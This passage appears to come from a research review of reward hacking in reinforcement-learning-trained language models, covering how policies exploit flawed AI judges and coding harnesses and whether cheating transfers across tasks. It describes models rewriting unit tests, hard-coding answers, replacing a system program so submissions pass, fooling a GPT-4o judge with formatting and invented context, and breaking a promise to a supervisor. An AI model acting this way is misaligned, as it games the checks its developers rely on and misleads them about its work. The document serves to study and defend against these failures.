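where N is the number of answers in a step, p is the starting policy's propensity to produce the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. The product p × FPR is the rate of rewarded exploits from the previous section, measured before training. Each step had 256 answers, eight for each of 32 prompts. To estimate p, the researchers sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy, and to estimate FPR they gave the judge the same pattern on 471 problems.

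Without intervention, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, so even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded only about one exploit every 36 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. They divided the 14 patterns into three groups and gave each pattern a share of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, depending on its group. They made three starting policies this way and rotated the shares among the groups, so that every pattern appeared once at each share (a Latin square). A given judge's false-positive rate for a pattern stayed the same across the three policies while their propensity to produce it changed, which let the researchers separate the two.

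The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three starting policies. Nine tested the other three judges on the hard problems, and three had no planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test answers that were wrong, fit the pattern, and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

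Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. Exploitation occurred in none of the three runs without planted patterns, but in all three of their counterparts with planted patterns.

The judge's general accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original model it was fine-tuned from. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original model in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

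Patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, far more than accidental contamination would supply. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its factors gave different predictions, and they recorded their predictions before training. In all six runs, the predictions based on exposure were correct about which pattern would be exploited first and the range of steps in which exploitation would begin. Two of these runs, both with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as judge, show how the factors trade off.

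| Run | Planted pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim that advanced algorithms confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Exploited from step 60 |
| A | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Not exploited |
| B | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Exploited from step 60 |
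| B | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Not exploited |

In run A, the winning pattern was the one the policy produced more often, even though the judge accepted it less often than the other. In run B, the less frequent pattern won because the judge accepted it three times as often as the other.

Exposure also predicted timing, and exploitation began about twice as early when exposure doubled. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited within the 300 training steps. That threshold is probably specific to this set-up, which used one small policy and a particular learning rate. The 12 successful runs also came from only three starting policies. The ranking has better support because it also held for the three judges outside the main comparison and for the six later runs.

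After a known flaw was blocked, policies often exploited another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In every repeat, the policy still exploited either a different pattern or the one it had exploited in the original run. Exposure correctly predicted the exploited pattern in three of the four repeats, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none.

A policy can replace its first exploit with another. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern had replaced the one learned first by step 300. The judge accepted the second pattern more often, and once the first pattern appeared in most of a group's answers, those answers no longer scored above the group's average. A researcher who plants one exploit and freezes the policy much later should therefore check which exploit the policy is using before looking for the planted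 one elsewhere.

### Why hard prompts matter

None of these exploits became established on easy problems. Problems counted as hard if the original policy had solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it had solved them five to seven times. Within each of twelve pairs of runs, the two runs had the same judge and starting policy and differed only in their problems. Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems in seven pairs, and only on the easy problems in none.

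GRPO's comparison within each group, described earlier, offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a prompt, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

The 7 and the 8 come from using the sample standard deviation. Early in training, the judges that policies could fool accepted about 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

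The judge also rejects some exploits, and these get a negative advantage. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, the advantage of producing a pattern is proportional to

(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

The expression is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general (q). The judge accepted the claim about advanced algorithms 61% of the time. For that claim, the expression is about 0.98 when q is 21%, as on the hard problems, and −0.06 when q is 64%, a typical value for easy problems. Training on easy problems would therefore slightly discourage the same exploit. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this expression by propensity, the product separated exploited from unexploited patterns a little better than exposure did, mainly because it gave lower scores to patterns on easy problems.

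The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Results with code also suggest that difficulty matters, though. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent cheating after they switched to harder programming problems and kept those on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only about 5% of the time. Difficulty depends on the policy, so a stronger model might not adopt an exploit on problems where a weaker one does.

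### Measuring exposure before testing transfer

Lyu and colleagues did not test transfer between environments, so the implications for such tests are inferences. If the exposed policy never learns the source exploit, it has learned little that the control has not. A lack of cheating in the target environment is then no evidence about the effect of shared graders or about a general readiness to cheat. Before source training, the researcher should estimate the exploit's exposure and the grader's acceptance rate for ordinary answers. The acceptance rate indicates whether the exploit will earn a positive advantage.

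Researchers need to make the same measurement in the target if training continues there. Suppose a policy tries an exploit in 2% of its answers in each of two targets, with 256 answers per step. Exposure is 4.6 under a shared grader that accepts 90% of the attempts, and 0.5 under an independent one that accepts 10%. The exploit would probably spread much sooner under the shared grader, even though the policy tries it equally often in both targets. Exposure also provides a way to measure whether exploits planted in different targets are equally easy to find, as required earlier. Researchers can adjust the flaws until the control's exposure to them is about equal across targets.

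Low propensities are hard to measure. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 sampled answers, its true rate could still be almost 0.075%. EleutherAI tried to estimate the rates of rarer exploits by starting the model's reasoning with text that leads towards cheating, then weighting each result by how likely the model was to write that text itself. Early in fine-tuning, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude, partly because many of the first exploits followed reasoning that never mentioned cheating. The trend in the estimates identified every exploit type that later passed a 10% rate, but the test mostly compared a model trained on exploits with models trained on other data. The method might show that an exploit is becoming more common, but it can't yet measure propensity well enough to calculate exposure.

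## Transfer between tasks with reused and unrelated test harnesses

Experiments that test a cheating policy on new tasks differ in how much of the source harness they reuse. Some keep its file layout and most of its instructions. Others give each exploit its own verifier or pair tasks whose graders look unrelated.

### The same two files

The harness for Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle is unusually open because it lets the policy edit the tests. The policy receives a solution file and a test file, and it returns edited versions of both. The harness then runs the returned tests on the returned solution, so a policy can pass by weakening the tests. For HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, a collection of harder programming problems, the researchers kept the two files, the output format and most of the wording, including the reminder that only passing tests earn reward. The policy writes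 a function instead of an arithmetic expression, but all the tasks are short Python exercises. Both targets therefore belong in the upper left cell of the four-cell design, which covers similar tasks with a shared grader.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate on HumanEval rose by 35 points, as noted earlier, and the rates of the other two models also rose. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of cheats among answers that passed the visible tests went from 4% to 41%. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after imitating the demonstrations and 17% after reinforcement learning, so most of that model's increase came from reinforcement learning. Final rates on LeetCode were lower, at 14% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10% for the other two. Penalising cheating on the puzzle cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's LeetCode rate to as little as 3%. With the penalised model as a rough control again, the transfer effect on LeetCode is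 about 11 points.

The models mostly rewrote the tests on the puzzle and hard-coded answers on HumanEval. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had generalised a disposition to exploit the reward rather than a particular technique. That inference depends on their monitor, which was instructed to flag solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned constants. The instructions did not mention rewriting the test file, so the monitor may have missed direct repeats of the source exploit. One of their examples also suggests that the new exploit resembled the old one. For a function that should find the largest divisor of a number, the policy returned the constant 1, with a comment about overriding the implementation to make the test pass. Its exploit on the puzzle had included a similar comment about overriding the test.

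Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, counted each type of exploit separately, which makes it easier to distinguish a repeated exploit from a new one. They trained Qwen3-8B on the same puzzle after the same imitation stage, then tested it on HumanEval and LeetCode problems, using a harness they had modified to be very similar to the puzzle's. The table shows how often, in percent, the two main exploits appeared.

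| Reinforcement learning | HumanEval, tests that always pass | HumanEval, hard-coding | LeetCode, tests that always pass | LeetCode, hard-coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| LeetCode problems without exploits | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| Puzzle with the flawed reward | 26.3 | 2.7 | 19.2 | 31.2 |
| Puzzle with a penalty for tests that always pass | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 28.8 |

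On HumanEval, the policy trained with the flawed reward mostly repeated the exploit it had learnt on the puzzle, replacing the tests with ones that always pass. The penalised policy had learnt a different exploit, which was to remove the check that each number is used once. It did this on about 26% of the puzzles, a change that the monitor behind the penalty could not detect. On HumanEval, it wrote always-passing tests no more often than the starting model did. When the harness is reused, the exploit that a policy repeats in the target seems to depend on which exploit the source rewarded.

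Hard-coding on LeetCode followed a different pattern, reaching about 30% after either kind of training on the puzzle. Neither policy could have practised hard-coding there, because each puzzle has only one instance and no held-back tests. LeetCode problems in this harness share the puzzle's flaw of editable tests and add a second flaw, visible test cases.

The model trained on exploit-free LeetCode problems is a rough control for both flaws. On LeetCode, the policy trained with the flawed reward edited the tests in some way 30 percentage points more often than this control and hard-coded 24 points more often. On HumanEval, the differences were 26 points and 2. The difference for the new flaw was small on HumanEval, where the starting model rarely hard-coded, but in proportion hard-coding rose about three and a half times on both targets. This would fit a general readiness to cheat that strengthens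 whatever cheating the model was already inclined to do, though the HumanEval rates are too low to confirm this.

The control was trained on one of the target families but not on the puzzle, so the comparison mixes exposure to the flaw with a difference in training tasks. Two of the three runs with the flawed reward also collapsed, and the average HumanEval score fell from 60.5% to 44.6%. This lost ability may explain some of the cheating, since a policy has more occasion to cheat on problems it can no longer solve. It cannot explain all of it, because the penalised policy hard-coded just as much on LeetCode while scoring only about 3 points lower there than the starting model, and higher on HumanEval.

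Ward and colleagues found more cheating on LeetCode than on HumanEval, whereas Khalifa and colleagues found less and suggested that harder problems make exploits harder to carry out. Unlike Ward's team, Khalifa's team counted only answers that passed the visible tests. Khalifa's team also showed the policy up to three tests, while Ward's sample LeetCode prompt contains a single test, which is easier to hard-code. The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to how much either source policy cheats.

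Ward and colleagues' paper is mainly about a training method called GRAFT, which offers another way to examine whether the two exploits come from one learnt tendency. GRAFT adds two small sets of parameters to a frozen model. A monitor flags answers with tests that always pass, and those answers update only the second set. All other answers on the puzzle update both sets. After training, the researchers remove the second set.

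With both sets of parameters in place, the policy hard-coded 30.8% of its LeetCode answers. Removing the second set reduced the rate to 7.6%, close to where it started. When training had not confined the flagged answers to one set, removal left the rate at 19.1%. What the policy learnt from rewriting tests and what made it hard-code answers were therefore largely in the same parameters. One broad tendency explains this more easily than two separate tricks. However, the remaining set had also been trained on exploit-free LeetCode problems, which may account for some of the drop.

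These results varied greatly from run to run. Across eight seeds of GRAFT with both sets in place, the total cheating rate on LeetCode averaged 39.6%, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points. On HumanEval, it averaged 8.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

### Changing what surrounds the task

Ward and colleagues also tried five versions of the prompt that departed further from the training harness. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying the overlap while keeping the same kind of task. In one version, the policy could see the tests but not edit them, which removes the part of the harness that the source exploit had defeated. On LeetCode, the hard-coding rate was still 40.6%, compared with 12.3% for the starting model.

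That version belongs in the upper right cell for the test-editing exploit, because the tasks are similar but the flaw is gone. The remaining difference of 28 points is good evidence that the policy had learnt more than how to edit a test file. The grader is still not fully independent, because much of the surrounding format is the same.

In the other four versions, cheating stayed within about 2 points of the starting model's rate. If the new prompts left a usable flaw in place, the policy's tendency to cheat depended on familiar details such as a file name or the reminder about reward. But the prompts may have removed the flaw, in which case the policy may have been just as inclined to cheat but had nothing to exploit. Counting attempts to cheat, including failed ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

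Either way, a researcher who moves a policy to new problems but keeps the instructions word for word may be measuring how well the policy recognises its training environment.

### A separate verifier for each exploit

EleutherAI's djinn testbed separates the flaws more thoroughly. Each of its 26 exploit types has its own flawed verifier, a program that checks the answer, and the testbed includes one secure verifier for comparison. The easiest exploit requires only a particular piece of text in a comment. A hard one relies on a verifier that calculates the expected answers from inputs the submission can alter. Learning the easy exploit would not help a model defeat this verifier.

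EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13, keeping the kind of task the same but changing the flaw. This experiment fits the upper right cell, although verifiers from one library may share some code. As reported in the previous section, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found the held-out exploits about equally often when asked to, but only GPT-OSS still cheated at a substantial rate when not asked.

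The two models did equally well when asked to find exploits, so the gap between them probably reflects a difference in their tendency to exploit rather than their skill. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. One exception was replacing mock functionality, an exploit neither model could use until after fine-tuning. But for GPT-OSS, a tendency to use abilities it already had seems to be the main thing that transferred to the new verifiers.

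Without the request in the prompt, cheating hardly transferred to an independent grader in Qwen but did transfer in GPT-OSS, so it is hard to generalise from either model alone. Testing only with the request would have hidden this difference completely. Both models had learnt the exploit from demonstrations, so the experiment does not show whether an exploit that a model discovered itself would transfer in the same way.

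Programs that pass the flawed verifier but fail the secure verifier, which serves as the reference, can be honest mistakes as well as exploits. Qwen 3 4B scored well on the exploit type in which the verifier tests too little because its honest programs contained bugs that the tests missed. Transfer will therefore seem higher to target verifiers with less thorough tests.

Djinn did not test the fine-tuned models on new problems under the 13 verifiers they had trained on, only under the 13 they had not. Comparing exploit rates under the two sets, with a control, would estimate the effect of sharing a grader if the exploits in both sets were about equally easy to find.

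IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* tests both immediate transfer and learning speed. A team led by Pin-Yu Chen built four training games with different flaws. The first rewarded safe replies, but the policy could distinguish tests from ordinary use by their writing style. The second let the policy grade its own answers, with only occasional audits. The third scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference, and the fourth left a score field editable. Success at one exploit generally carried over to others without further training, and it helped models discover new exploits faster. Student models trained on a cheating model's output also cheated more.

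The games differ in both their tasks and their flaws, so they fall in the lower right cell. IBM Research reports the direction of these effects but no rates. Faster learning of a second exploit is also ambiguous without the control described earlier, which gets the same practice under a sound reward.

### Tasks with unrelated graders

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2024) reported an early result for dissimilar tasks in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*. They wrote eight sets of multiple-choice questions, each with its own scoring rule that rewards a bad answer. In one training set, the policy earns a point by agreeing with a person's mistaken belief. In one test set, it chooses between a sensible program and a list of special cases written to pass the given tests, including one incorrect test.

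The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo by expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to every question, a program picked the one with the highest reward, and the model was trained on the picked answers. After training on four sets of questions, the model chose the rewarded bad answer on the four held-out sets 2.6 times as often as before. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point, on the set about an email assistant that could hide a complaint about itself, to 19 points, on the set about choosing between programs. The model also reasoned more often about how someone would evaluate its answer.

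A second experiment shows why comparing against a model that wasn't fine-tuned is risky. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to imitate either cheating or honest answers. In most settings, even the model trained on honest answers cheated more than the original model. They suggest that any fine-tuning may weaken a model's safeguards, or that practice helps it understand the questions. Training on cheating answers still had a larger effect, with a cheating rate 1.3 to 2 times that of the best baseline.

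Similarity between tasks seemed to matter too. In another test, one copy of the model trained on 500 answers that agreed with the user's opinion, and another on 500 unfiltered answers to the same kind of question. Training on agreement raised cheating on every set except the email assistant and the choice between programs, the two that the researchers thought were least like the training questions. Yet expert iteration had its largest effect on the choice between programs, possibly because its four training sets were more varied, though the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

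Beigi and colleagues tested how policies transfer between coding and conversation, and found that training on either code gaming or sycophancy increased the other. Training on code gaming raised the sycophancy rate of Llama-2-7B by 22.5 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the sycophancy task itself raised it by 35.6 points from the same starting rate, so training on code gaming produced more than half of the increase that direct training did.

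However, the training was unusual because the policy, which Beigi and colleagues call the Hacker, earned reward both for a high score and for evading a second model, the Auditor, which tried to detect exploits. This reward encourages the policy to try many kinds of cheating. The sycophancy measure also has another possible explanation, since a policy that had only become less sure of its answers would give way more often too.

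The graders may have had more in common than the tasks. The Auditor uses the internal activations of the reward model, a network that scores the policy's answers. Beigi and colleagues trained Auditors on one kind of cheating and tested them on the others, which makes sense only if the same reward model, or a very similar one, scored the answers in every case. That would make the experiment closer to the lower left cell than the lower right.

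Even so, the policy was probably using more than one trick. Auditors transferred poorly between code gaming and the other two kinds of cheating, sycophancy and padding answers. They scored 0.55 to 0.62 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, compared with 0.75 to 0.77 between sycophancy and padding. So code gaming and sycophancy looked quite different inside the reward model, although training on either increased the other.

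Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment is more like ordinary training on a large mix. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on many coding environments with exploitable flaws, some public and some of their own. Neither model read about the exploits beforehand. The researchers included flaws that a memorised trick should not be able to exploit, hoping to force the models to study each problem. This only partly worked. When GPT-OSS could neither overwrite the tests nor answer them case by case, it learnt to replace a system program that the harness relied on, which made every submission appear to succeed.

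On held-out environments, the trained models attempted exploits much more often than the untrained ones, and succeeded more often. These environments included ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, and a chess game against a strong engine. In another, the model had to speed up a calculation and could cheat by acquiring more processors than it was allowed. GPT-OSS cheated there more and more as training went on, mostly by doing the long calculations before the timing began, an exploit the researchers had not expected.

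The same models were surprisingly bad at exploiting other environments. One involved log files and resembled part of the training mix, so Yudelson and Ivanov expected the models to exploit it every time, but the models did not find the exploit. In a maze environment, the policy could search the file system for the program that calculated its reward. It seldom looked, but the few times it found the program, it exploited it successfully. The models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped.

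Most of these targets belong in the lower right cell, and the coding ones in the upper right. Shared and independent graders are hard to distinguish here, because a policy trained on dozens of harnesses may have encountered a flaw similar to almost any coding flaw. The comparison is again only with the untrained models.

### A toolkit or a pursuit of reward

Transfer without a shared grader could mean that the policy has learned many reusable tricks, or that it has learned to pursue reward in general. Yudelson and Ivanov favour the first explanation because cheating rose most in coding tasks similar to training and in tasks where the scoring method was easy to guess. They argue that a general drive for reward would have increased cheating fairly evenly wherever reward could be gamed. The models' character also seemed unchanged, as they showed almost none of the wider misbehaviour that MacDiarmid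 and colleagues had found after training with documents about exploits.

Uneven results are weaker evidence for a toolkit than they appear, because a policy that sought reward everywhere but was poor at finding flaws would also succeed in some environments and fail in others. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that limited capability may explain part of the pattern, and that a slight penalty for long answers during training may have discouraged exploration. In a number-guessing environment, both models' failures look more like poor search than a failure to seek reward, because the models took the most highly rewarded action when they came across it but rarely explored enough to find it.

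In the test described earlier, Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, removed the need to search by using invented documents to teach a model which coding style its grader prefers. They ran the test on two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that had learnt to edit the unit tests in coding tasks. One started from GPT-OSS 120b and the other from Kimi K2.5. These may be the models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained, since the starting models match and both teams thank the same researcher for help, but Højmark and colleagues do not say so.

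Training on exploits increased the average shift towards the grader's preference by 53 points for GPT-OSS, but only from 2 points to 15 for Kimi. When the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, the shift for GPT-OSS rose from 29 to 83. The documents never mentioned the exploits from training. Having learned tricks for defeating test files would not explain why a model writes its loops the way a grader prefers, so these results are the best evidence that training on exploits can produce a more general pursuit of reward.

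The much smaller effect in Kimi fits Redwood's impression that it had developed a weaker tendency to cheat, and Yudelson and Ivanov also had more trouble training it. But the documents described a grader and leadership at OpenAI, which may have little relevance to a model from another company. Comparing each model with its original version removes part of this problem, though a test with little relevance to Kimi could still understate the change.

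The two findings conflict less than the interpretations given for them. Højmark and colleagues told the model what the grader rewarded, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov usually left it to find out. A policy can readily take a known route to reward yet do little to find an unknown one. The other experiments fit this distinction reasonably well. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found transfer with multiple-choice questions, where the exploit was always one of the options. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* uses 8,993 tasks, and the prompt states how the reward will be calculated. Fine-tuning on mildly harmful exploits led to a large increase in successful cheating on other tasks.

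*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found further signs that models can learn to pursue reward in general. Models fine-tuned on harmless exploits preferred less knowledgeable graders and wrote reward functions that gave themselves the maximum reward. Neither behaviour depends on a flaw in a particular harness. But these models learnt by imitation, not by reinforcement learning.

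In the four-cell design, a low cheating rate under an independent grader therefore has at least two explanations. The policy may not tend to cheat, or it may tend to cheat but fail to find the flaw. Running each independent target twice, once with the flaw described in the prompt and once without, would help separate them. The control would need the same description.

Neither side of the debate has a control with a sound reward, and another result from Højmark and colleagues suggests that this matters. They applied their test to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its response to conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

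The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the work only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after learning from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

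Nobody designed the o3 run to teach cheating, although some of its graders may have had flaws. If reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities makes a model more attentive to its grader, some of the 53-point increase in GPT-OSS may have come from the reinforcement learning rather than the exploits. A control trained without the exploits would probably cheat more too. Subtracting its cheating rate would isolate the exploits' effect but hide the increase from reinforcement learning, so the control's rate should be reported next to the transfer effect.

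## Keeping the judge and changing the task

An AI judge can grade almost any question that has a reference answer, so developers can reuse one judge, along with any flaws it has, for many tasks without writing new tests.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes the best-documented example, which arose by accident in 16 GRPO runs meant to teach models when to decline a question. Su trained four models, each on four mixes of tasks. One mix contained only maths problems and another only HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The other two combined both with unanswerable questions. For HotpotQA, GPT-4o graded each answer against the reference as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and only a grade of "correct" earned reward.

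Su took the judge's prompt from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Su then evaluated the policies on 150 questions from a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, again with GPT-4o as the judge. None of the policies had trained on SimpleQA questions.

Fifteen of the runs looked normal. The exception was the run that trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA. Its judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 training steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. Its judged accuracy on HotpotQA rose from about 30% to about 95% over the same period. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, which a small model is unlikely to learn by practicing on other questions, so Su suspected the judge.

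The size of the jump is uncertain. The training curve peaks near 95%, but in Su's end-of-training sample the judge accepted only 31.3% of the SimpleQA answers. Su calls this sample the cleaner snapshot but doesn't explain the difference. With 150 questions, the standard error is about 4 points, so the choice of questions can't account for a gap of more than 60 points. The two figures probably come from different checkpoints or different settings for generating or grading the answers. All the checks below use the lower figure.

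### What each check rules out

Su first searched each answer for the reference answer or its significant words. The table shows the resulting percentages as counts out of 150 answers.

| Policy | Judged correct | Contains the reference | Judged correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 8 (5.3%) | 12 (8.0%) | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 47 (31.3%) | 10 (6.7%) | 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, mix with 45% HotpotQA | 7 (4.7%) | 15 (10.0%) | 2 |
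| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 6 (4.0%) | 6 (4.0%) | 2 |

This rules out a real gain in knowledge. The judge accepted seven answers containing the reference both before and after training, so the whole increase in accepted answers came from answers without it. Text matching is a crude check because it misses correct paraphrases and counts wrong answers that mention the right name. Even so, the exploited policy had fewer matches than the untrained model, although its answers were much longer and so more likely to include the reference by chance.

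If the 40 accepted answers without the reference count as rewarded exploits, the exploit rate is 26.7%. The closest control is the same model trained only on maths, where no AI judge gave the reward. The judge accepted five of that model's SimpleQA answers. Even if all five were wrong, the transfer effect would be about 23 percentage points. The control is rough because the maths-only model was trained on different tasks.

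Su then had the judge grade the exploited policy's answers five more times. The judge accepted 33.1% of the SimpleQA answers on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and gave 95–97% of answers the same grade every time. This check rules out randomness in the judge's grading as the explanation for the acceptance rate. It can't show whether the grades are right, since a judge can repeat the same mistake.

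On HotpotQA, 59% of the exploited policy's answers contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a section of made-up "Key context", compared with at most 13%. To test whether presentation alone could change the judge's grades, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to several policies' answers without changing their content, then graded them again. For the policies that had not learnt the exploit, judged accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points on SimpleQA and by 7 to 13 on HotpotQA. When GPT-5 did the reformatting, the gains were 12 to 17 points.

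These gains are good evidence that the judge responds to more than an answer's content, if the reformatting left that content unchanged. GPT-4o may have added correct facts, since Wei and colleagues found that it could answer 38.2% of the original SimpleQA questions. GPT-5 probably knows more of the answers, so its larger gains could come from either that knowledge or better formatting. Searching the reformatted answers for the reference answers would show whether the models added them.

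Formatting also explains only part of the exploit. It raised the untrained model's score on SimpleQA from 5.3% to 17.3% with GPT-4o and 20.0% with GPT-5, about halfway to 31.3%. The policy presumably found something more specific, perhaps the invented context. Removing the headings and the "Key context" sections from its answers, separately and together, would show how much each contributed.

Su argues that the policy had already learned the style the judge scores highest, so reformatting could only lower its score. The HotpotQA results fit this, with losses of 4.0 and 5.3 points, although those losses amount to only six and eight answers. The SimpleQA results are mixed. GPT-5's reformatting lowered the policy's score by 1.3 points, but GPT-4o's raised it by 10.0, nearly as much as it raised the other policies' scores.

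### Separating the judge's model from its prompt

This experiment belongs in the upper left cell (similar tasks, shared grader). The policy may have learnt to look for whatever the judge rewards, or it may have learnt to answer every factual question in one style. Either would produce the same jump on SimpleQA. Telling them apart requires an independent grader with a comparable flaw.

It is also unclear whether the judge's model or its prompt was at fault, because training and evaluation shared both. Some evidence suggests that the model alone was not at fault. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted and one in plain prose. The share of choices for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one was 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.40 to 0.76 for the other four. GPT-4o also showed almost no preference for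 longer answers. But Soumik's judges compared two answers without a reference, so GPT-4o may behave differently when it grades a single answer against a reference.

The prompt has known weaknesses. Wei and colleagues disagreed with the grader on only two of the 300 graded answers they read, but nobody had optimised those answers to fool it. In *SimpleQA Verified*, the source of Su's evaluation questions, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for harder cases. They graded each answer ten times at a high temperature, which makes verdicts more random, and read the answers whose verdicts disagreed most. Additional information, approximate numbers and hedging often led to inconsistent verdicts, so they revised the prompt. Their finding fits a flaw involving long answers, but Su observed the grader steadily accepting wrong answers, which is a different problem from inconsistent grading.

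The answer matters in practice because many other projects use the same prompt, so teams that have never shared code can still share part of a grader. *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, in the public evaluation library Inspect Evals, uses GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.5 as its default SimpleQA grader, the same model and temperature as in Su's training. *SealQA* (2025) pairs the prompt with the smaller GPT-4o mini, and *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) reuses it for a question-answering agent.

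Four gradings of the exploited policy's saved answers would begin to separate the model from the prompt.

| Judge model | Prompt | Shared with training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | Model and prompt |
| GPT-4o | Short alternative | Model only |
| A different model | SimpleQA | Prompt only |
| A different model | Short alternative | Neither |

For each judge, the researcher would measure the share of wrong answers it accepts from the exploited policy and subtract the share it accepts from a control, because some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose the difference is 27 points for the original judge. If the difference is still 25 points with the short prompt but falls to 5 with another model, most of the flaw is in the model. If changing either the prompt or the model brings it down to 5, the exploit needs both. The temperature should stay the same throughout. Using all 1,000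 questions in SimpleQA Verified would cut the standard error of a rate near 31% to about 1.5 points.

Regrading shows which judges accept an exploit that the policy learnt against GPT-4o, but not whether a policy trained against one of the other judges would find an exploit of its own. Testing that requires new HotpotQA training runs with each of the four judges, using several seeds per judge.

Those runs could easily fail to produce the exploit. Su saw the effect in only one of 16 runs, apparently with a single run for each combination of model and mix. Four of the runs used only maths and never trained against the judge, so the exploit appeared in one of the 12 runs that could have learnt it. Even when a judge is exploitable, a policy may rarely discover the exploit on its own because it hardly ever produces the answers that fool the judge, as in the runs without planted patterns in *Which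 Loopholes Get Found?*. However, up to 22% of answers in Su's normal runs had headings, so formatted answers were not that rare. The successful style may have been a less common combination, or the judge may not have rewarded headings enough on their own. Planting the style in fine-tuning data would make its discovery depend less on luck.

After finding the exploit, Su replaced the judge's prompt with a five-line version for checking only whether the two answers mean the same, and set the temperature to 0. Su has since trained many more policies and seen no more reward hacking. This is weak evidence that the new judge is safer. Su uses it for both training and evaluation, so a policy that gradually learnt to exploit it would appear to be improving on both. The original exploit was also rare. If each run with the new judge still had a one in 12 chance of producing an exploit, the probability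 of seeing none would fall below 5% only after 35 runs. A regular reference check would be more informative than further runs without a visible jump.

### Planting a known bias

Su had to work out afterwards what had fooled the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding the flaw themselves. In their testbed, CHERRL, one AI judge scores an answer by a rubric and another looks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

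biased reward = clean reward + α × b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The average gap between the biased and clean rewards is therefore α times the share of answers that earn the bonus. Dividing the gap by α gives the rate of rewarded exploits directly, even if the clean judge makes mistakes. Those mistakes matter for deciding whether the answers got worse. In a check by two of the researchers, the clean judge's scores differed from human scores by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

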